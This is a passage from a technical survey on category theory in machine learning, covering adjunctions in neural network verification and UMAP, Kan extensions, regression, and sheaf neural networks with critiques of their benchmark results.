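The first part of the reply is persuasive, since most interpretability research concerns networks that are already trained. The correspondence is weaker. The paper asserts it in one sentence without proof, and minimizing a loss is different from requiring that something stay exactly the same. The paper concedes elsewhere that its interpretations are in practice partial maps and not full functors, which undermines the first row.

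Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) raise two other objections to the symmetry approach in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They argue that it doesn't specify how breaking a symmetry would make an actual interpretability method fail, and that it could lead researchers to miss structure that affects a model's behaviour but doesn't respect the symmetries people find natural. The second objection also applies to Gauderis and colleagues' code, which they suggest should favour sparse, low-dimensional or hierarchical models. An analyst who searches with it will tend to find parts of that kind, whether or not they matter most to the network.

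## Adjunctions in verification, dimensionality reduction and regression

Explaining a network and proving something about it both require leaving out detail. To prove something about every input in a range, we can't consider each input separately, so we have to use a rough description that covers them all. An adjunction between exact and rough descriptions guarantees that each exact description has a best rough one.

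### What an adjunction is

Take a functor F from one category to another and a functor G going back. They form an adjunction if, for every x in the first category and y in the second, the arrows from F(x) to y match the arrows from x to G(y) one to one. The matching must also be natural, so that composing with a further arrow and then matching gives the same result as matching and then composing. Mathematicians call F the left adjoint and G the right adjoint. (Cartesian frames, a formal model of agents, use a similar condition.)

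Programmers use an adjunction when they split up a function of two inputs. A function that takes a price and a tax rate and returns a total matches exactly one function that takes only the price and returns a rule for turning tax rates into totals. Here F turns the set of prices into the set of all pairs of a price and a tax rate, and G turns the set of totals into the set of rules that produce totals from tax rates. F and G are not inverses, but any question about functions from the pairs to totals can be restated as a question about functions from prices to the rules.

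An ordered set has at most one arrow from one element to another, so the matching only concerns whether an arrow exists. An adjunction between ordered sets is called a Galois connection, and it requires that F(x) ≤ y exactly when x ≤ G(y). Rounding up is an example. 2.3 rounds up to 3, and a whole number is at least 3 exactly when it is at least 2.3. Rounding up therefore gives the best whole-number approximation from above.

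Applications of adjunctions rely heavily on the theorem that left adjoints preserve colimits and right adjoints preserve limits. Colimits include unions and other ways of gluing objects together, and limits include intersections.

### Proving bounds on a network's output

Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation in 1977 as a way to prove facts about a program without running it on every input. The analyst replaces sets of values with simpler descriptions, such as intervals. A map α sends each set of numbers to the smallest interval around it, and a map γ sends each interval to the set of its points. The interval α(S) fits inside an interval I exactly when every member of S is a point of I, so α and γ form a Galois connection. (Gauderis and colleagues had a similar pair in mind in their footnote about explaining a function and rebuilding it.)

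One family of neural network verifiers works this way. For example, an engineer might need to prove that a network computing ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, never outputs more than 1.5 when x lies between −1 and 1.

| Quantity | True range | Interval analysis |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| ReLU(−x) | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| Sum | [0, 1] | [0, 2] |

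The network computes the absolute value of x, so the engineer's claim is true. Interval analysis gives a sound bound, because no output falls outside [0, 2], but the bound is too loose to prove the claim.

Every step of the analysis used the tightest possible operation on intervals. For any function f, the Galois connection supplies this operation, which applies f to all the interval's points and puts the smallest interval around the results. The overall result was still loose because the intervals for the two neurons don't include the fact that one neuron is always zero when the other is positive. Composing the tightest operations can therefore lose precision, which is why the boxes around activations in the earlier example broke the functor equation. The composition is still sound if each step is, as it was in that example.

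The engineer can repair the proof by splitting the input range. When x is between −1 and 0, the first neuron is always 0 and the second lies in [0, 1], so the sum is at most 1. The same argument works for the other half of the range. But splitting takes much more computation in larger networks, because halving the range of each of 20 inputs already produces about a million cases.

Another repair is to track how each neuron depends on x. On this range, ReLU(x) is at most (1 + x)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When we add the two bounds, x cancels and leaves 1, which proves the claim without splitting.

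### When there is no best description

Linear inequalities of this kind describe polyhedra, which generalize polygons to higher dimensions. Polyhedra retain the relationships that intervals lose, but they don't form a Galois connection with sets of points. A disc has no smallest polygon around it, since one can trim a corner off any polygon that contains it. The theorem about adjoints also rules out a Galois connection, because γ would preserve intersections if it were a right adjoint, but the intersection of all the polygons around a disc is the disc itself, which is not a polygon.

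Networks built only from linear maps and ReLU avoid this problem if the set of inputs is a bounded polyhedron. Each layer then produces a finite collection of polyhedra, which has a smallest enclosing polyhedron. The problem returns if the activation function is curved or the inputs form a ball around some starting image.

Exact polyhedra also take a lot of computation, so a verifier may keep only one lower and one upper line for each neuron. Under this restriction, even a single ReLU has no best description. When x is between −1 and 1, the best upper line for y = ReLU(x) is (1 + x)/2. For the lower line, both y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x are correct, but the first wrongly allows y = 0 at x = 1, and the second wrongly allows y = −1 at x = −1. Neither description contains the other, and the verifier can keep only one. The better choice depends on what the engineer wants to prove.

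Practical verifiers therefore often keep γ, which gives the meaning of each description, and drop α. This doesn't affect soundness, because the soundness proof uses only the fact that each description contains all the real values. Where a Galois connection does exist, it also gives a way to derive the best operation and a standard for judging how much precision an operation that needs less computation loses.

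An annual competition tests the progress of verifiers of all kinds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on the latest round, which compared the tools' speed and scalability on standard hardware, with standard file formats for the networks and the properties to prove. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes the previous round, in which eight teams took on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks.

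Neural network verification is a working field with shared tests for comparing competing tools, although verifying neural networks in general remains an open problem. A proof also needs a precise claim, such as that no small change to the pixels of a given image changes the classifier's answer, and alignment researchers often lack one.

### UMAP and the geometry it was derived from

UMAP is one of the most widely used methods with a categorical derivation. McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) introduced it in *UMAP* for drawing complicated data on a page. Each data point might be a cell with thousands of gene measurements, or a list of a network's activations. UMAP gives the points positions in the plane, chosen to keep neighbours together as far as possible. Wegmann (2026), in *The Theory behind UMAP?*, counted about 19,000 citations of the paper by August 2025.

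The derivation has four stages:

1. UMAP assumes that the data lie evenly on some curved surface. Since real data are rarely even, it gives each point its own measure of distance, stretched or shrunk to suit the gaps around that point. These measures usually disagree with one another.
2. It converts each point's view of its surroundings into a fuzzy simplicial set. A simplicial set is a shape glued together from points, edges, triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts. In the fuzzy version, each piece also has a strength between 0 and 1.
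3. It merges all these shapes into one by taking their union.
4. It builds a similar shape from the positions in the plane, and moves the positions to make the two shapes as alike as possible.

The adjunction belongs to the second stage. Its left adjoint turns fuzzy simplicial sets into metric spaces, which are sets of points with distances between them. An edge of strength a becomes two points at distance −log a, so a strength of 0.5 becomes a distance of about 0.69. The right adjoint turns metric spaces into fuzzy simplicial sets, and gives two points at distance d an edge of strength e⁻ᵈ.

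These match because UMAP's theory uses the same arrows that Carlsson and Mémoli used for clustering, which are maps that never increase a distance. An arrow from an edge of strength a into a metric space therefore picks out two points whose distance d is at most −log a. This is equivalent to a ≤ e⁻ᵈ, so the pair's edge in the fuzzy simplicial set must have strength at least a. McInnes and colleagues defined the left adjoint by gluing, so it preserves colimits. From this they inferred that a right adjoint exists and derived its formula.

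The program computes much less than this theory describes. It keeps only points and edges, which form an ordinary weighted graph, because triangles and larger pieces take a lot of computation. Other details came from trial and error. For example, McInnes and colleagues chose to scale each point's distances so that the strengths of the edges to its k nearest neighbours add up to log₂ k. If an edge has strength a when scaled from one endpoint and b from the other, the program combines them as a + b − ab, so 0.6 and 0.5 become 0.8. The theory allows other formulas for the union, but McInnes and colleagues recommend this one because it worked best.

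### The loss that the program minimises

The last stage needs a measure of how much the two graphs differ. For each pair of points, let μ be the strength of their edge in the data and ν its strength in the plane. The published loss sums −μ log ν − (1 − μ) log(1 − ν) over all pairs. The first term pulls neighbours together and the second pushes other pairs apart. Each pair's contribution is smallest when ν equals μ, so a perfect layout would reproduce every edge strength derived from the theory.

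A million data points form about 500 billion pairs, so the program only processes a sample of them. It picks each edge with probability μ and pulls its ends together. Each time, it also picks a few points at random, five by default, and pushes one end of the edge away from them. Damrich and Hamprecht (2021) calculated the average effect of this procedure in *On UMAP's true loss function*. The pull has the right weight, but the push has a weight of about 5 log₂(k)/n instead of 1 − μ, where n is the number of data points and k is the number of neighbours per point. With 10,000 points and 15 neighbours each, that is about 0.002, whereas 1 − μ is 1 for nearly every pair.

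This changes what the program aims for. With a push of weight w, a pair's loss is smallest when ν = μ/(μ + w). Taking w = 0.002 gives these targets:

| Strength in the data | Target under the published loss | Target under the actual procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.990 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The program treats weak and strong edges almost identically, so it keeps little more from the strengths derived in the theory than which points are neighbours.

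Damrich and Hamprecht tested this on gene measurements from cells of the worm *C. elegans*. They reversed the strengths, so that each point's most distant listed neighbour got the strongest edge and its closest got the weakest. The picture came out about as good as before, and perhaps slightly better, which suggests that the strengths don't matter much. The published loss also rose during much of the run, while the loss they had derived fell.

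In another test, they ran UMAP on 1,000 points from a flat ring to produce a flat picture, starting from the original positions. Ideally, the points would have stayed where they were, but UMAP squeezed the ring almost to a line. Its result scored 70,235 on the published loss, where lower is better. A layout with all the points infinitely far apart would score better, at 62,959. When Böhm and colleagues had earlier tried to minimise the published loss more faithfully, the points did fly apart. *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (2022) also describes too much repulsion when a program uses the published loss.

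UMAP works partly because its program departs from its theory. Damrich and Hamprecht tentatively suggest that sampling makes the layout easier to optimise by balancing the total pull and the total push. They also show that the program can produce thin strands from data that have none, so when strands appear in a UMAP plot of a network's activations, it is worth checking whether the activations really lie along lines.

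### What the theory contributed to UMAP

The simplest defence of the theory is that it led to a very successful tool, since McInnes and colleagues say that they developed UMAP because of its mathematical foundations. The theory also had a lasting effect on the loss function. Because it treats each edge as a separate member of a fuzzy set, the loss is a sum over pairs and doesn't require a total across the whole dataset, as t-SNE, the leading method at the time, does. This makes sampling easy, and sampling is much of the reason that UMAP is fast. However, the sampling technique came from earlier methods, and McInnes and colleagues gave the theory too much credit when they attributed UMAP's ability to handle large datasets to its "topological foundations".

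The theory is a poor explanation of why UMAP works. It is based on exact distances, so it predicts that reversing the strengths should matter, but reversing them did not matter.

The mathematics also had problems, many of which Wegmann traces to an unpublished draft by David Spivak that carried warnings about possible errors. Spivak's draft treats a triangle as a filled-in shape in space, and one of the theory's maps flattens it to an edge by adding its last two coordinates. Such maps should never increase a distance, but this one does. The points (1, 0, 0) and (0, ½, ½) are about 1.22 apart in ordinary distance, while their images, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are about 1.41 apart. Wegmann fixes this by measuring distance as the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates, which makes both distances 2. He also fixes formulas that divide by zero or take its logarithm, and gives precise definitions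 where the UMAP paper was vague.

None of these errors stopped the program from working, which is further evidence that it depends only loosely on the theory. After the repairs, Wegmann confirms that the edge strengths around each point match those the right adjoint produces. He leaves open whether the merged graph matches the theory's union, and he is not convinced by McInnes and colleagues' suggestion that its edge strengths are probabilities. He adds that his work can't establish whether the framework explains UMAP's performance.

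*Probabilistic Foundations of Fuzzy Simplicial Sets for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) proposes a way to interpret the strengths as probabilities, by treating a fuzzy simplicial set as the result of choosing an ordinary one at random. For example, suppose we join two points whenever their distance is below a random threshold, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1. The chance of joining points at distance d is then e⁻ᵈ, which is the strength that the adjunction gives. The rule a + b − ab becomes the chance that at least one of two independent events happens. The paper uses this interpretation to design a variant of UMAP, which behaves much like the original. This interpretation gives the strengths a clearer meaning, but it doesn't make the usual UMAP program reproduce them.

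### Learning by Kan extension

McInnes and colleagues define the left adjoint on single pieces first, then extend it to every shape by gluing. This is an example of a Kan extension, which extends a functor defined on some objects to others in the best available way. Supervised learning similarly aims to extend known answers for some cases to all the rest.

Suppose an engineer tests four shelves of the same design. The shelves with 2 kg and 4 kg on them hold, and the shelves with 3 kg and 5 kg collapse. She wants a rule that flags dangerous loads, and she assumes that a heavier load is never safer. The results contradict this assumption, because 3 kg broke a shelf and 4 kg didn't, so no rule can agree with all four. There are two natural compromises:

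- The left Kan extension flags a load if any tested load at or below it caused a collapse. It flags everything from 3 kg up. Of all the rules that respect her assumption and flag every observed collapse, it flags the least.
- The right Kan extension flags a load only if every tested load at or above it caused a collapse. It flags everything over 4 kg. Of all the rules that respect her assumption and flag no load that held, it flags the most.

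The left and right extensions are each adjoint to the operation that restricts a rule to the tested loads. The left extension predicts every collapse in the test data, and the right extension gives no false alarms there. They disagree from 3 kg to 4 kg, where the data conflict with the assumption.

Dan Shiebler, the lead author of the 2021 survey of the field, has used Kan extensions to derive a simple classifier and a procedure that learns how to cluster from labelled examples, and he has tried both on real data. The approach is appealing because its guarantee about the training examples follows from the definition, without gradient descent. But the guarantee doesn't cover new cases, and a single bad record can change the result a lot. If someone misread the scales and the shelf recorded at 3 kg was really carrying 6 kg, that mistake alone has moved the left extension's danger line from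 5 kg to 3 kg.

The method also depends heavily on the ordering. Loads can be ranked from lightest to heaviest, but if shelves are described by load, age, humidity and thickness, one ranks as worse than another only if it is at least as bad in all four respects. With hundreds of features, hardly any two cases are comparable. The left extension then has no tested case below a new one, so it classifies the new case as safe by default. Someone first has to find an ordering that makes the data informative, which for images or text is most of the learning problem.

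### Parameters and residuals in linear regression

*The Gauss-Markov Adjunction Provides Categorical Semantics of Residuals in Supervised Learning* (Kamiura, 2025) offers an adjunction as a step towards explainable AI. It concerns linear regression, which predicts a list of observations y as Xa, where X is a table of known inputs and a is a list of parameters. The residual r = y − Xa is the part of the data that the model fails to predict. Least squares chooses the parameters that make the residual as small as possible.

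Kamiura treats the possible parameters as one category and the possible data as another. Following Lawvere, each category has a distance between any two objects instead of a set of arrows. The functor F turns parameters into predictions, and G turns data into their least-squares parameters. F and G form an adjunction because, for any parameters a and data y, the distance from F(a) to y in the data category equals the distance from a to G(y) in the parameter category.

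The smallest example is fitting a single number to two observations, where least squares gives the average. For the observations (2, 6), the average is 4. The guess a = 3 predicts (3, 3). On the parameter side, Kamiura measures how far the predictions move when the guess changes from 3 to 4. They move from (3, 3) to (4, 4), a distance of √2. On the data side, he subtracts (3, 3) from (2, 6) to get (−1, 3), then replaces this with its best fit, (1, 1), which also has length √2.

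The two sides agree because the distance on the data side ignores anything the model can't fit, which is awkward for a theory of residuals. The observations (4, 4), (2, 6) and (−96, 104) all have the average 4, so they are at distance 0 from one another, even though the model fits the first pair perfectly and the last very badly. Kamiura proves that the residuals produced during gradient descent have the least-squares residual as their categorical limit. But under his definition of distance, that residual is at distance 0 from the zero vector, so the zero vector is an equally good limit.

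The adjunction follows in one line from the definitions of the two distances, so the result is a restatement of least squares. Kamiura reports no experiments and leaves neural networks to future work. He points out that residuals are also central to modern architectures such as the transformer. But the residual in regression is the error left over after fitting, whereas a residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so that the layer only has to learn a correction. An account of one doesn't automatically apply to the other. The categorical form also seems unlikely to make regression clearer to anyone, since regression is already among the most transparent models in use.

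### Does freedom explain overfitting?

The best-known adjunctions in algebra include those between free and forgetful functors. A forgetful functor discards structure, and its left adjoint, the free functor, adds structure without imposing unnecessary equations. For example, the words spelled with the letters a and b form a free structure under joining. If a has the value 1 and b has the value 2, there is exactly one way to extend these values to all words so that joining words adds their values, and it gives "abb" the value 5.

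In *Freedom Is All You Need*, Bushelli and Pascoe (2026) use free categories, which consist of all the paths through a graph, but they don't apply this adjunction to neural networks or derive any of their results from it. A forgetful functor appears only as an example. "Freedom" in the title refers mainly to free functions, a class that mathematicians first studied for matrices. A free function respects changes of coordinates, and if its input consists of two independent blocks, it handles each block separately.

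Bushelli and Pascoe want to explain why very large networks often predict well when, by classical statistics, they should overfit, or learn chance features of their training data. Networks are not linear, so the theory of free functions doesn't apply to them directly. They therefore replace each space with a space of functions on it, and each network with a linear operator between those function spaces. They prove that, for a broad class of spaces, this can be done so that different maps get different operators. They also prove that if a free function extends along every path in a suitable region, it extends uniquely to the whole region.

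To explain overfitting, they suggest in a remark after these theorems that a large network acts like many small networks side by side. In their account, training improves each small network and then puts its weight on the best, so adding neurons widens the search. They report no experiment to test this. The idea plausibly explains why large networks fit their training data so easily, but the puzzle is why these networks also do well on new data. The argument doesn't explain that, and searching through more candidates for the best fit is a standard way to overfit.

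The theorems may not apply to ordinary networks. For the account of overfitting, Bushelli and Pascoe consider only bounded operators, meaning there is a limit to how much they can stretch a function. They cite a result that for large classes of these function spaces on ℝⁿ, only affine maps (a linear map plus a constant) have bounded operators. A network with ReLU layers is usually not affine, so they would need to find function spaces in which such networks give bounded operators.

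## Sheaves: joining local data and detecting when it cannot be joined

A theorem by Bushelli and Pascoe gives conditions under which extending a function along separate paths produces a single function on a whole region. Sheaf theory studies such problems in general. A presheaf attaches data to every part of a space and restricts the data on a larger part to any smaller part inside it. It is a sheaf if local data that agree on their overlaps always glue to exactly one piece of data on the whole. For example, temperature maps of neighbouring counties that agree wherever they overlap combine into exactly one map of the region.

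Machine learning researchers mostly use a version for graphs, in which the data are vectors and linear algebra can measure how much they disagree.

### Cellular sheaves and the sheaf Laplacian

A cellular sheaf assigns a vector space, called a stalk, to each node and edge of a graph. It also assigns a linear map, called a restriction map, from each node's stalk to the stalk of each edge attached to it. In 2021, Jakob Hansen and Robert Ghrist proposed an interpretation, explained in *Sheaf-MPNN* (Borgi, Severino and colleagues, 2026), in which each node is a person with a private opinion and each edge is a conversation. The restriction map describes how the person expresses their opinion in that conversation. Two neighbours agree if they express the same thing, even if their private opinions differ.

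Bodnar, Di Giovanni and colleagues (2022) note in *Neural Sheaf Diffusion* that a cellular sheaf is a functor. Its source category has the graph's nodes and edges as objects, with an arrow from each node to each of its edges. No two of these arrows can be composed, so any choice of linear maps gives a functor. A sheaf's contribution therefore depends on the maps that somebody chooses or learns.

A global section is a choice of one vector for every node such that the two ends of every edge agree. To measure how far a state is from this, take the difference between the two expressed values on each edge, square its length, and add up the results. The total is the state's energy. The sheaf Laplacian is the matrix L for which the energy of a state x is xᵀLx. At a node v, it computes

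(Lx)ᵥ = Σ Fᵥᵀ(Fᵥxᵥ − Fᵤxᵤ),

where the sum runs over the edges at v, u is the node at the other end, and Fᵥ and Fᵤ are that edge's two restriction maps. The energy is zero exactly when x is a global section. If every map is the identity, L is the ordinary graph Laplacian, and a global section gives all the nodes of a connected graph the same value.

Suppose two people each have an opinion that is a single number, and they share one edge with maps 1 and −1. They agree if x₁ = −x₂, so the energy is (x₁ + x₂)². The ordinary Laplacian gives (x₁ − x₂)² instead:

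```
sheaf Laplacian        ordinary Laplacian

   (  1   1 )             (  1  −1 )
   (  1   1 )             ( −1   1 )
```

The state (1, −1) has energy 0 under the sheaf Laplacian and 4 under the ordinary one. For (1, 1), the two energies are swapped.

Diffusion repeatedly moves the values a little in the direction that lowers the energy, ending at the nearest global section. Ordinary diffusion takes (3, 1) to (2, 2), while diffusion on the sheaf takes it to (1, −1).

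Now take a triangle with nodes A, B and C. The edges A–B and B–C have maps 1 and 1, so their ends must have equal values. The edge A–C has maps 1 and −1, so its ends must have opposite values. Any two of these conditions have a nonzero solution, such as (1, 1, 1) for the first two, so checking the edges one at a time would not reveal a problem. But the first two conditions force A and C to be equal and the third forces them to be opposite, so the only global section is (0, 0, 0).

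A value of 1 carried around the triangle from A comes back as −1, which shows the fault. The Laplacian's smallest eigenvalue measures how serious the fault is. Here it is 1, so any state whose squared values add up to 1 has an energy of at least 1. If all three edges required equal values, the smallest eigenvalue would be 0.

### Agreement between agents

Hansen and Ghrist modeled how opinions change through discussion as diffusion on a sheaf. *Neural Networks as Local-to-Global Computations* (2026) restates their theorem that this process converges to a consistent state. It also describes their version of the model in which people adjust both their opinions and how they express them.

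Two people with opinions 1 and 3, who both start by saying exactly what they think, can reach agreement in several ways. They can both move to 2, or they can keep their opinions while the second person learns to say only a third of what he thinks. The maps from what each person thinks to what he says can also both shrink to zero, so that neither says anything. All of these states have zero energy, so zero energy shows that people express the same thing, but their opinions may still differ. Anyone who applies the model to AI agents, as *Applied Sheaf Theory For Multi-agent Artificial Intelligence (Reinforcement Learning) Systems* (2025) proposes, has to decide which maps the agents may change.

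### Neural networks that learn a sheaf

Graph neural networks classify the nodes of a graph, such as the users of a payment system, by repeatedly combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. Many average the features, which works well if neighbours tend to belong to the same class but poorly on heterophilic graphs, where neighbours tend to belong to different classes. Fraudsters, for example, mostly trade with honest users, so averaging makes the two look alike. Averaging over many layers also tends to give all nodes nearly the same features, a problem known as oversmoothing.

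Restriction maps can avoid both problems, because neighbours can agree on an edge while their features stay different. Hansen and Thomas Gebhart introduced sheaf neural networks in 2020, but they built the sheaf by hand for artificial data whose generating process they fully knew. Bodnar and colleagues made the sheaf learnable by training a small network that takes the features at the two ends of an edge and outputs the restriction maps. Each layer of their model then applies one step of diffusion, with trainable weights and a nonlinear function.

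Their main theorems concern what diffusion can separate if it runs forever:

- Suppose a connected graph has two classes of equal size, and every edge joins members of opposite classes. Ordinary diffusion cannot separate the classes from any starting point, even with positive weights on the edges. With maps of opposite sign, as in the one-edge example, diffusion separates them from almost every starting point.
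- With three or more classes, one number per node is never enough.
- With diagonal maps, as many numbers per node as there are classes are enough. With orthogonal maps, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length, two numbers can handle four classes and four numbers can handle eight.

Bodnar and colleagues conclude that any node classification task reduces to diffusion with the right sheaf. This result is of limited help because the sheaf in their two-class proof gives one sign to nodes in the first class and the other sign to nodes in the second, so building it requires already knowing each node's class. They also prove that a large enough network can learn any sheaf on a graph if no two edges have the same pair of features. However, *A Bochner Weitzenböck Decomposition for Cellular Sheaf Laplacians* (2026) notes that neither kind of result describes which sheaves training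 reaches. Bodnar and colleagues offer some evidence on this from a small experiment on an artificial two-class graph, where training made the two ends of every edge opposite in sign, as the theory suggests.

They then tested three versions of their model on nine standard datasets. This table gives percentage accuracy on the six most heterophilic, with the best of the three sheaf models in each case. The last column is for a network that ignores the edges completely:

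| Dataset | Best sheaf model | Best other model | Difference | No edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 85.95 | 84.86 | +1.09 | 80.81 |
| Wisconsin | 89.41 | 87.65 | +1.76 | 85.29 |
| Film | 37.81 | 37.54 | +0.27 | 36.53 |
| Squirrel | 56.34 | 55.17 | +1.17 | 28.77 |
| Chameleon | 68.68 | 71.14 | −2.46 | 46.21 |
| Cornell | 86.49 | 85.68 | +0.81 | 81.89 |

The sheaf models came first on five of the six datasets, but by small margins. The largest lead was 1.76 points, on a dataset where the winning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.74 points across ten ways of splitting the data. Testing three versions also gave the sheaf models more chances to come first. They beat a plain graph convolutional network by much more on some datasets, such as Texas. Beating it there doesn't show that a model uses the graph well, because the plain network's accuracy was only 55.14%, far below that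 of the network that ignored the edges.

### Duplicated pages and stronger baselines

The Squirrel and Chameleon benchmarks were themselves seriously flawed, because copies of the same article appeared in both the training and the test data. Both are networks of Wikipedia articles, and the task is to predict how much traffic each article gets. *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily* (Platonov, Diskin and colleagues, 2023) found that 2,978 of Squirrel's 5,201 nodes and 1,387 of Chameleon's 2,277 were duplicates, with the same links and exactly the same traffic as another node. One group of duplicates in Squirrel had 48 nodes. A model could therefore find the answer for a test article by looking for a training article with the same neighbours.

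Removing the duplicates changed the rankings. The top model on Squirrel fell to tenth place, and its accuracy dropped from 68.93% to 35.92%. Platonov and colleagues did not include neural sheaf diffusion in this comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the sheaf models' accuracy came from the duplicates. They also criticised the Texas, Wisconsin and Cornell datasets, which have at most 251 nodes each, and one class in Texas has only one node.

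Platonov and colleagues collected five new heterophilic datasets, on which standard graph networks almost always beat the specialised ones. But a position paper, *Graph Learning Will Lose Relevance Due To Poor Benchmarks* (2025), points out that they ran the standard networks under one protocol and the specialised networks with their original code. When the paper repeated the standard runs without certain architectural additions, a graph convolutional network's score on one dataset fell from 73.69 to 44.41. Much of the standard networks' strength therefore came from additions that the specialised networks may not have had.

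*Deep Neural Sheaf Diffusion* (2026) reports that its versions with diagonal maps consistently beat the original 2022 model and standard baselines on heterophilic data, including the filtered Squirrel and Chameleon datasets. The baselines include a graph attention network and a network that doesn't use the graph's edges.

Fiorini, Coppola and Liò (2026), in *Benchmarking Sheaf Neural Networks for Inductive Tasks*, set a higher bar. They used 14 datasets on which models have to make predictions for graphs they didn't see in training. They put sheaf layers into a training recipe that had recently made ordinary graph networks competitive with much more expensive models, then compared the results with the published scores. After 1,890 screening runs, they trained the best sheaf designs in full. On no dataset did these match the strongest baseline. Some of the results were:

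| Dataset | Measure | Best sheaf model | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PATTERN | Accuracy | 86.8% | 87.2% |
| MNIST, as graphs | Accuracy | 97.5% | 98.7% |
| Peptides-func | Average precision | 0.638 | 0.726 |
| ogbg-molpcba | Average precision | 0.236 | 0.298 |
| ZINC | Error (lower is better) | 0.088 | 0.057 |

In the screening runs, general components of the recipe, such as residual connections, accounted for 26.7% of the variation in scores, while all the sheaf-specific choices together accounted for 21.1%. Orthogonal maps, which had done best overall for Bodnar and colleagues, did worst here. Fiorini and colleagues suggest that because these maps preserve length, they can't weaken the signal from an unhelpful neighbour. Giving each node more numbers helped on nearly every dataset, but the gain was no larger on datasets that require information to travel far across the graph,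 so it seems to have worked like any other increase in model size.

Some of the gap may come from using a setup that suits other networks better. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, hurt the sheaf models' performance on all 14 datasets. On one dataset, they failed almost completely until the experimenters removed a standard normalisation step that caused the ordinary networks no trouble.

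A library by Borgi and colleagues now makes such comparisons easier to run. It implements 15 families of sheaf networks without explicitly building the sheaf Laplacian, as many earlier programs did. For a graph with 10,000 nodes and 8 numbers per node, that matrix has 80,000 rows and 80,000 columns. The library instead uses the formula for (Lx)ᵥ, which needs only a node and its neighbours, and Borgi and colleagues prove that these local calculations reproduce the original models. Ordinary graph networks are the special case in which every restriction map is the identity.

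### Does a trained network need its maps?

According to Borgi and colleagues, Hernandez Caralt and colleagues found in 2026 that even fixed identity maps were competitive with learned ones on the usual heterophilic benchmarks. Yet replacing the learned maps in a trained sheaf network often makes it fail badly. *Learned, Relied Upon, or Necessary?* (Liu, 2026) shows how both results can be true.

Suppose a network multiplies its input by −1 and then multiplies the result by a final weight of −1, so the output equals the input. If we replace the first −1 with 1 and change nothing else, every output has the wrong sign. But if we also retrain the final weight, it becomes 1 and the output equals the input again. The original trained network relied on the sign change, although the task never required it.

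Liu tested Deep Neural Sheaf Diffusion on Platonov's five new datasets. All 50 trained networks, ten per dataset, relied on their maps. On Minesweeper, replacing a trained network's maps with the identity lowered its AUROC by 0.371, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, a network retrained on Minesweeper with shared maps, meaning the same pair on every edge, did better than the full model. On four of the five datasets, retrained networks recovered the full model's performance with either shared maps or maps shuffled randomly among the edges. Which edge had which map mattered only on Roman-Empire, where the full model kept a lead of 6.75 percentage points over the shuffled version and 3.91 over a shared map with the same number of parameters.

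These results weaken the claim that sheaf networks learn a geometry that the task requires. They matter less for explaining a particular trained network, because that network does use its maps.

Liu also proves, for a simplified classifier, that the correct labels do not determine most of each map. If the classifier reads only the first coordinate of a transported vector, the second row of a 2 × 2 map can contain any numbers. A d × d map has d² − d free dimensions, or 56 out of 64 for an 8 × 8 map. A researcher who looks for meaning in a learned map may therefore be studying numbers that have no effect on the classifier's output.

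### Networks of causal models

The data on a sheaf can also come from causal models. Causal abstraction, covered earlier, relates one detailed model to one simpler model. In *Networks of Causal Abstractions*, D'Acunto, Di Lorenzo and Barbarossa (2025) join many models into a network. Each agent has its own model, which may be wrong and may be more or less detailed than its neighbours' models. D'Acunto and colleagues do not assume that a single correct model underlies them all.

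Each edge joins two agents whose models are related by a linear abstraction, and the sheaf compares them at the finer level of detail. Suppose one agent models the returns of two industries, and another models only the sector that contains them. If the abstraction has weights 0.6 and 0.8, it summarises industry returns of (6, 8) as 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 8 = 10. The sector agent's restriction map takes 10 back to (6, 8), while the industry agent's map at most reorders its values. Exact agreement therefore requires that the detailed model contain no variation that the simpler one leaves out. Returns of (10, 5), for example, also have the summary 10, but they don't match (6, 8).

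The agents compare probability distributions, here mixtures of Gaussians (bell curves). For networks whose abstractions are consistent with one another, D'Acunto and colleagues prove necessary and sufficient conditions for a global section to exist. These conditions depend on the states that have zero energy under the Laplacian. They also prove when diffusion of the agents' knowledge converges to a global section. Their algorithm for learning a network from data finds the abstraction for each edge separately and limits the search by using the fact that abstractions compose.

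They tested the algorithm on synthetic data and describe its performance as competitive with methods from their earlier work. They also built a trading system with five agents from real returns on industry portfolios at two levels of aggregation. They specified the true network themselves, generated a global section from it, and recovered the network from that section with high precision. This shows that the algorithm works on data that fit its assumptions, but not that models built independently by different agents would fit together in this way.

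The method needs no causal graphs or data from interventions, which makes it easier to apply, but agents can agree under it while disagreeing about what causes what. For example, if two variables have a joint Gaussian distribution, a linear model in which the first causes the second can produce the same distribution as one in which the second causes the first. Two agents with these opposite models could match perfectly on their shared edge. D'Acunto and colleagues suggest that their framework is relevant to mechanistic interpretability because combinations of causal models may explain a language model's internal states better than a single one, but they did not test it on a language model.

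### Paraphrases in language models

*Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning* (Grant and Wang, 2026) is one of the few papers so far that apply sheaves to language models and compare the results with another method. Grant and Wang ask which parts of a model's activations stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence. Each sentence is a node that holds the model's activations, and an edge joins two phrasings of the same fact. A single map P sends the activations at both ends to a smaller space, where the method compares them.

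Suppose two phrasings of one fact have activations (3, 1) and (3, 5), and two phrasings of another have (7, 2) and (7, 4). The first coordinate never changes within a pair, while the second changes by 4 and by 2. The method therefore keeps the first coordinate as content and treats the second as phrasing. (A coordinate that had the same value for every sentence would also pass this test, but it would reveal nothing about the facts.)

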